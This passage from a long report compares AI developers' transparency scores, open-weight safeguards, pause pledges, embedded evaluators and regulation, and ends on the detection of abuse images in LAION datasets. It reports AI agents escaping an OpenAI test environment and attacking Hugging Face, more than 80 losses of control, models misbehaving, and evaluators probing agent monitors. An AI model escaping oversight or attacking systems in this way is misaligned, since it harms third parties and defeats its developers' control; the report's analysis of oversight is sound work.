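| Monitoring after release | 86% | 10% | 45% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed somewhat more than closed developers about how they made their models, but much less about risks and safeguards. Their figure for monitoring was low, partly because developers can't monitor copies on other people's computers. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own online services, and neither earned any points for monitoring. IBM, also an open developer, earned full marks for it.

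### What separates the companies best

Wan and colleagues also compared companies by their customers, by whether they prepared their own reports, and by country. Two other comparisons concern voluntary cooperation. One is by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers formed in 2023 to share safety practices. The other is by whether a company had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes a way to comply with the EU's AI law. The final row below adds a comparison by whether a company has a mission guardian, which only Anthropic and OpenAI do.

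| Comparison | Average if yes | Average if no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses (4 of 13) | 68.0 | 28.6 | 39.4 |
| Prepared its own report (7) | 54.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Has an open flagship (5) | 50.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 |
| Signed the EU code, fully or partly (8) | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| Has its headquarters in the US (9) | 43.0 | 35.5 | 7.5 |
| Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (5) | 38.4 | 42.1 | -3.7 |
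| Has a mission guardian (2) | 40.5 | 40.7 | -0.2 |

Whether a company sells mainly to businesses best separates the high scorers from the low scorers. A plausible reason is that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask about training data and test results before buying. Few people ask such questions before using a chatbot. Amazon is an exception, since it sells mainly to businesses but scored slightly below Google.

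The way the researchers chose companies probably exaggerates this gap. They contacted 23 companies, and most of those that refused to take part are not in the index. One said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. The researchers scored xAI, Midjourney and four others without their cooperation because these companies seemed too important to leave out. The only business-focused companies in the index are four that volunteered.

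A developer's score depends partly on the effort it puts into preparing a report. Company staff know things that outsiders can't easily find, such as how the firm organises its AI teams. For 59 per cent of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Discussion with the researchers also raised scores, by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, more than the gap between open and closed developers.

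Wan and colleagues tried to separate effort put into reporting from general openness about practices by looking at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as code or documentation. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company earned two of the six points, so the averages on the remaining four indicators were 2.6 and 1.5. The companies that prepared reports were therefore also more open in ways that can't result from filling in a form.

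The effort of preparing a report doesn't fully explain why companies' scores differ by type of customer. Among the seven companies that prepared reports, the four that sell mainly to businesses average 68 and the other three about 36. The gap is large, but it is based on very few companies.

The two comparisons about voluntary cooperation are less informative. The EU published its code in July 2025, partway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues doubt that it had affected disclosure yet. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the index, also helped write the code. The Frontier Model Forum's members all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one.

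Mission guardians made no visible difference to transparency, as one would expect from their legal role. Anthropic scored 11 points higher than OpenAI, so a safety-first purpose might help a little, but one company isn't enough evidence to establish that.

### Changes since 2024

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 score isn't directly comparable with the 2024 score, because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They also made some questions stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained. The group of companies also changed, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

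Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The Foundation Model Transparency Index used stricter questions in 2025 than in 2024. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

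Meta's and Mistral's transparency scores fell the most. Mistral's dropped from 55 to 18 as its flagship went from open to closed, which fits the idea that openness and transparency go together. But Meta's dropped from 60 to 31 while it was still releasing its flagship's weights. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta went from the most transparent in 2023 to the least transparent in 2025.

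These scores describe models from early 2025. Wan and colleagues expected disclosure about training data to improve, because EU law requires developers to publish a summary of it, with penalties possible from August 2026.

### Safeguards that open-weight developers report

Wan and colleagues' index has few indicators about the particular dangers of open release. Casper and colleagues looked for these in developers' own documents. In October 2025 they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models that year, and read the technical report for each one's most popular model family. They looked for five kinds of safeguard suited to open weights:

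- removing harmful material from the training data
- training the model to resist tampering
- testing what the model could do after tampering
- releasing it in stages
- making copies traceable

| Model | Developer | Removing harmful training data | Testing after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
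| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A full section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

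None of the ten reports mentioned the other three safeguards. A developer may have used them without reporting it, though a company that had tested its model against tampering would have good reason to say so. Casper and colleagues measured only how much each developer wrote, not whether its methods worked. They also left out separate filter programs, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish alongside their models, because users can easily switch the filters off.

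OpenAI, which keeps its flagship model closed, is the only developer to report such tests. Its researchers adapted its open model, gpt-oss, for misuse to find out how dangerous it could become. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on one set of biology questions, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add some new biological capabilities, and the company released it anyway. Readers who disagree with that decision can examine some of the evidence behind it.

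### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) describes growing fears about AI-powered hacking at the time. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

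The model therefore failed twice as often as it would have without the change. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33 per cent. Anyone can download the new model, and even with the material removed, it is far more capable at hacking than any model Moonshot had released before.

K3 had some hacking ability, but it was limited. When American and British government testers gave it initial access to a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Its relative weakness at hacking may have come from gaps in its training data. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Those answers would contain little about attacks because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier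 US models by a wide margin*). If the accusation is true, K3 is an accidental example of the method Moonshot later used deliberately.

Further training might undo the protection in K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed cyberattack material only from that later stage, the base could still contain knowledge of attacks, and further training would bring it out. The best evidence for filtering comes from models whose developers removed the material from the first stage of training.

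Maier also pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out. The weights came out on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka recorded in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders can now repeat the hacking test and measure how much ability returns after further training, but they can't confirm what Moonshot removed, because that would require the training data.

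### A framework for deciding what to release

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is an attempt to settle such questions before release. Tse and colleagues tell developers to judge a model by what a well-funded group could make it do after tampering, not by how it behaves as released. They also ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope with the harm. Developers should then put the model in one of three zones:

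- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for tampered versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a limit for a danger such as biological weapons, so the developer suspends the release.

Z.ai had already staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, citing the danger of misuse. It gave the model to selected security partners first, then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is more than the company reported for GLM-4.5 a year earlier, and it happened after the Future of Life Institute had given Z.ai an F for risk assessment. The account of the release comes from Z.ai's own statement, which does not show how demanding the evaluations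 were.

The framework leaves the most important decision to the developer, and no outside body has to agree that a model is green. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement rather than a calculation, and they take their specific limits from a companion document written for AI in general. A developer that finds out after release that a model belongs in the red zone can only ask hosting sites and other companies to help limit the damage.

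The framework also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI escapes human direction, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is reasonable given the evidence they had, but a developer that can't shut down every copy of a model would have fewer ways to respond if it did happen.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

The signatories of Mozilla's 2023 statement expected public scrutiny to make AI safer. Open-weight models can also help hospitals, banks and governments find security weaknesses in their own systems without sending sensitive information to another company. Tse and colleagues add that open models reduce dependence on a few providers. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

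Some supporters also distrust the motives of closed developers. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, accuses a few leading companies of presenting open models as dangerous and their own products as the defence. Those companies gain when customers fear free alternatives, but their warnings could still be right.

The main objection is that attackers may benefit more than defenders. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. Unreliable tools also suit attackers better. Someone attacking a hospital can let a model fail a thousand times, but the hospital can't install a thousand faulty repairs to find one that works. The objection is strongest when defence is slow. A software company might fix a flaw within days, whereas preparing for a new disease could take months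 or years.

Open release has already contributed to serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also read the reports for six image and video models that researchers had linked to deepfakes, and found that only two mentioned removing harmful training data. Özcan and colleagues found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but warned that this is weak evidence about more capable ones.

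Publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available to download. This is a good reason to be less strict with a small model than with the first open model to match the best closed ones. But comparing each new model only with the best one already available can also justify a long series of bad decisions. If each new model raised an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task by two percentage points over that baseline, each release might look acceptable, yet after ten of them the chance would be 20 points higher. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the total increase as well as each release.

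Some benefits of openness don't require publishing the weights. A developer can give auditors full access to a model under controlled conditions, so they can examine its inner workings without the public being able to copy it. Özcan and colleagues propose matching the degree of access to the evidence that a model is safe. This would preserve much of the value of inspection, but not the ability to run a model privately or build on it freely. The developer would also still choose who inspects the model, and could stop inviting auditors who cause trouble. Publishing the weights removes that control, because the developer can't take the model back from people who have already downloaded it.

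## Commitments, outside testers and regulators

Besides publishing documents, a developer also responds to governments that ask for promises and evaluators that ask to see internal data. It can refuse both requests, but refusing a regulator with a subpoena is much harder.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about keeping their models safe and secure and earning public trust. Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the 16 companies had kept them. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had let outsiders attack its model to look for weaknesses. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it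 had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies were weakest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent for this commitment, but that can't be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators.

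A company that scored zero for weight security may still have good security, since describing its defences could help thieves. The scoring was generous for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks, but eight of those made no models of that kind and passed automatically.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, although their legal forms differ.

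| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Forum members with a mission guardian (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 81.7% |
| Forum members without one (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta) | 70.8% |
| Inflection | 36.7% |
| Nine other companies outside the Forum | 41.1% |

The gap between members and non-members is about 34 points, three times the gap between members with and without a guardian. Forum membership probably isn't the whole cause, since the members are mostly very large and all six signed in the first round, in July 2023. The Forum has also published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep commitments like these.

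The smaller gap, between the two companies with guardians and the other four members, is about three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met two of the 30 indicators: testing for every type of risk named in the commitments, and signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. So the companies with guardians did give outsiders more access to their models, though there are only two such companies.

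Inflection is a useful test of PBC status because it is a PBC but not a large company. The chatbot start-up signed in the first round, but it scored slightly below the average of the other companies outside the Forum. This result needs some caution because Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. Inflection did meet one indicator that only Google also met, by giving its trust and safety staff a part in pre-launch checks, but its score still fits the expectation that PBC status does little on its own.

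Openness made no visible difference to scores. Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, which had all released the weights of leading models, averaged 52 per cent. None of them earned a point on the three indicators for weight security, which matters less when anyone can download the model. Without those indicators, their average would be 57 per cent, the same as the average for all 16 companies.

Nobody scored the companies before they made their commitments, so the study can't show that the commitments changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done because of it.

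### Pledges to pause development

Several companies also promised to stop work on their own models if the danger grew too great. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that rule with a promise to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on.

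OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would pause development or release, or take other steps, if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready. A year later it presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every developer adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework told staff to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk they couldn't reduce. The Future of Life Institute says all four companies have weakened or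 abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

All four companies retreated from their pledges, regardless of legal form. Two of the four have mission guardians. At Anthropic, the board had to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the company's guardians had a chance to object.

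The retreat doesn't make these four companies worse than their competitors. In 2026 the institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai, so those developers had no comparable pledge to weaken. A rating that penalises companies for breaking safety pledges but not for failing to make them would favour companies that never made any.

Kaplan's argument resembles Fried and Reiter's objection to guardians, and it has the same weakness when the danger comes from the company's own model. A pledge also loses much of its value if the company can rewrite it just before it becomes burdensome. Outsiders would have learned the most about Anthropic's priorities from the policy at that point.

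Within days of one another in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would act only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

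Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after their models misbehaved that summer. If those reports are accurate, the companies' actions were less conditional than their promises, since both slowed down on their own shortly after loosening their commitments to do so. But outsiders must rely on the companies' own accounts of how much they slowed and what they gave up by doing it.

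### Letting evaluators inside

Evaluators can check some of these claims if a company lets them see its internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced models. Anthropic reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators could examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

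METR published the results three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

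METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected.

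Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. That division would have been one of the most direct measures of how much priority a safety-first company gives to safety.

Anthropic appears to tolerate criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and badly worded staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access that August. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five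 days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the models it expected rather than those it had observed, so the review may have influenced the decision without fully persuading the company.

Anthropic has had more control over other METR work. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had access to the model for ten business days and received scores and answers from Anthropic. METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Reports that carry an evaluator's name can therefore differ considerably in how independent they are.

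OpenAI began a similar programme a month after Anthropic. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them or their successors.

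| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people on site, equal to about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about removals | That they happened, and whether conclusions depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

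On paper, OpenAI's limits on redaction are slightly stricter than Anthropic's. But Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps careless remarks from being published, but it could also make frank employees less useful as sources.

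NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of that promise, but he praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing the company to start. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

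The terms vary by group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well the company's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR may set its own priorities, but only within that run.

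Companies without guardians have also worked with METR, which lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in trying out risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot covering several companies, for which METR offered a "silent exit option" that let a company withdraw without public notice. METR explained that it designed the process this way because it depends on good relationships with companies. A silent exit makes it easier for a nervous company to take part, but it also hides the refusals that would be most useful for comparing companies.

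Access alone won't settle how dangerous a model is. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, said Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Cotra objects more fundamentally that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape control. Until they do, an auditor's report is largely one more expert judgement. She would rather companies published the underlying evidence, which Anthropic's redactions prevented.

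### Evaluators and open-weight developers

METR's published list of its work since 2023 includes reviews of named models or risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral. This is partly because evaluators don't need a developer's permission to download and test an open-weight model, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3.

Downloading DeepSeek's weights wouldn't reveal whether AI is speeding up DeepSeek's research, whether staff use a stronger unreleased model, or whether anyone monitors what that model does. METR had to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI to stress-test the systems that monitor their AI agents, and it found new weaknesses at each.

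The clearest example of outside review before an open release is OpenAI's gpt-oss. METR recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on how dangerous the model could become after tampering, and later published its advice and OpenAI's follow-up. OpenAI normally keeps its best models closed, yet it invited more outside review of this open model than several developers that specialize in open models are known to have invited for theirs. OpenAI already had a relationship with METR and staff who could run the experiments, which probably mattered more than whether the model was open.

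### The EU code, state laws and the Paris Call

Signing a voluntary document is easier for a company than letting outsiders read its internal data, but it can still show which companies are willing to accept public expectations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the European Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and objected that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list.

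Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs. Meta, which did not sign, still has the same legal duties and has to find its own way to prove that it meets them. A company may sign as much because it finds the code convenient as because it welcomes oversight.

The Paris Call of November 2026 has less legal force. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. The signatories promised to have shutdown mechanisms and to share warnings about serious incidents, but accepted outside testing only "where appropriate". They set no deadlines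 and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document was too weak.

The table covers six companies whose position on both documents is known.

| Company | Mission guardian | EU code (August 2025) | Paris Call (November 2026) | METR lists it as a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
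| Microsoft | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| Google | No | Signed | Did not sign | Yes |
| Meta | No | Refused | Did not sign | Yes |

Whether these companies have a guardian matches their record of cooperation better than their openness or purpose does. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two with guardians, cooperated in all three ways, and each of the other four missed at least one. If every pair of the six companies had been equally likely to be the two that cooperated fully, the chance of its being this pair would have been one in 15. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had the most to gain from looking cooperative after that summer's incidents, and each has responded to the other's promises. For instance, Altman's pledge on evaluators followed Anthropic's.

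Openness explains little about which companies signed. Mistral has released more of its leading models than most of the companies in the table, and it signed both documents. Meta refused to sign the EU code while its flagship model was open and stayed out of the Paris Call after moving to closed models, so its attitude to such agreements doesn't seem to depend on how it releases models. Safety orientation alone can't explain the pattern either, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed both documents without having a safety-first purpose.

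Mistral also shows why signatures are poor evidence of safety practices. It signed every commitment available in Europe, but ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey and came last in its index. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises open models because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. That objection has some merit for safeguards on a released model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

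Companies' positions on state laws are harder to tabulate because companies often lobby through trade associations. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a federal testing agreement. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

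New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and asked Congress for a national law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was then helping to fund a political group that campaigned against the law's sponsor, Alex Bores. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their stated safety commitments, but did not advise Anthropic to do so. This is some evidence that developers with a safety-first purpose are more supportive of regulation, but Anthropic is again the only case.

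These laws apply according to a developer's size, not whether it is a nonprofit or a company. California's duty to publish a framework covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. It would not apply to a small charity or to Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars from investors but no product.

### California's suit against OpenAI

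On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over an attack in July. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it kept such tests under strict control.

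According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office says OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents. In reply to subpoenas, it allegedly sent a small amount of public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that had described some of the incidents to other organisations.

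No court has ruled on these allegations. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers, and some details of the attacks could help criminals repeat them. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which Bonta treats as proof of poor monitoring.

OpenAI seems to have been more forthcoming with evaluators than with the state. In August, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which would have been hard to do without OpenAI's records. A company can agree with an evaluator in advance on what to examine and what to keep confidential, and can end the relationship if it goes badly. It has no such control over an attorney general, who can use the information to seek penalties. So a company's willingness to work with METR is a poor guide to how it will treat a regulator.

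The suit also tests whether a nonprofit's legal form brings stronger oversight. Bonta named both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC it controls as defendants. His office supervises charities and took part in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. But he brought this case under California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, which he could equally have used against Google or Meta.

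## The record of nonprofit and publicly funded developers

The OpenAI Foundation is unusual among nonprofits because it controls one of the world's largest AI companies. Most nonprofit and publicly funded developers are far smaller, and the main ratings leave them out. Anyone who wants to know whether nonprofits are more careful has to look at them one at a time, and it helps to ask the same questions of each:

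- Did it publish its training data?
- Did it publish a risk assessment before release?
- Did outsiders test the model or dataset first?
- Can people report harm to it?
- What did it do after criticism?

### Ai2, EleutherAI and Apertus

Ai2, EleutherAI and the Swiss developers of Apertus publish their training data, which is rare. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. That model is Apertus, which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025.

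Public training data lets outsiders check things they can't check from a model's weights alone. With Ai2's OLMoTrace tool, anyone can find passages in an OLMo model's training data that match its answer word for word. Casper and colleagues count Ai2's and EleutherAI's datasets among those that helped the field by showing how their creators chose and filtered the text.

Nonprofit and publicly funded developers have published less about risk than Anthropic and OpenAI. Ai2 and the Apertus developers report scores on standard safety tests, such as whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. These tests are much less extensive than the tests for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI run. Ai2 and the Apertus developers also accept requests to remove personal data, but they cannot remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

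EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether developers can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open-weight model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the researchers filtered such material out of the training data, trained models on what was left, and tampered with the models to see whether the knowledge came back. The resulting models had much less of this knowledge and were resistant to being taught it. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents. Kyle O'Brien worked on both their paper and *Deep Ignorance*, so their judgement isn't independent.

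The study is some of the best evidence for a safeguard that most commercial open-weight developers describe in a few sentences or not at all. It is weaker evidence about how EleutherAI would treat a product, because these were research models with no customers waiting for them. The government researchers were also partners in the study, not outside testers of a finished model.

EleutherAI has also faced criticism from authors, who objected that its best-known dataset, the Pile, contained pirated books. EleutherAI later helped build the Common Pile, which consists of openly licensed and public-domain text.

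### An early warning about LAION

LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes lists of links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers download the images and use them to train image generators. In 2021 LAION released LAION-400M, a list of 414 million links with captions, as an open alternative to a private dataset that OpenAI had used.

LAION also set up a search page, and users soon complained that ordinary words brought up pornography and violence. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found that even "aunty" returned pornographic images, and that some searches returned images of rape. They also found that of the 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for South Asian people, in the caption, 11,782 (34 per cent) had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION's own filter had marked only 164 of these as unsafe and had rated 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe.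 The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", so some of the matches were probably harmless, but the search results confirmed the users' complaints.

LAION's staff knew that its dataset might contain child abuse images. In 2021 its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that they had tried to remove such images, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out" (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023). LAION later released LAION-5B, a dataset 14 times as large. The company Stability AI funded it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

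### What Stanford researchers found in LAION-5B

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began examining LAION-5B in September 2023. An outside researcher had found a suspicious entry and couldn't get anyone to act on it. US law bars most people from looking for or viewing images of child sexual abuse, so Thiel needed a method that didn't involve seeing them. He described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

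1. He took the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such images, checked the matches.
3. Using the numerical descriptions of images that came with the dataset, he searched for others similar to the confirmed ones. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
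4. Software from the child-safety group Thorn looked for abuse images that nobody had recorded before, and the Canadian centre checked the likeliest ones.
5. He compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

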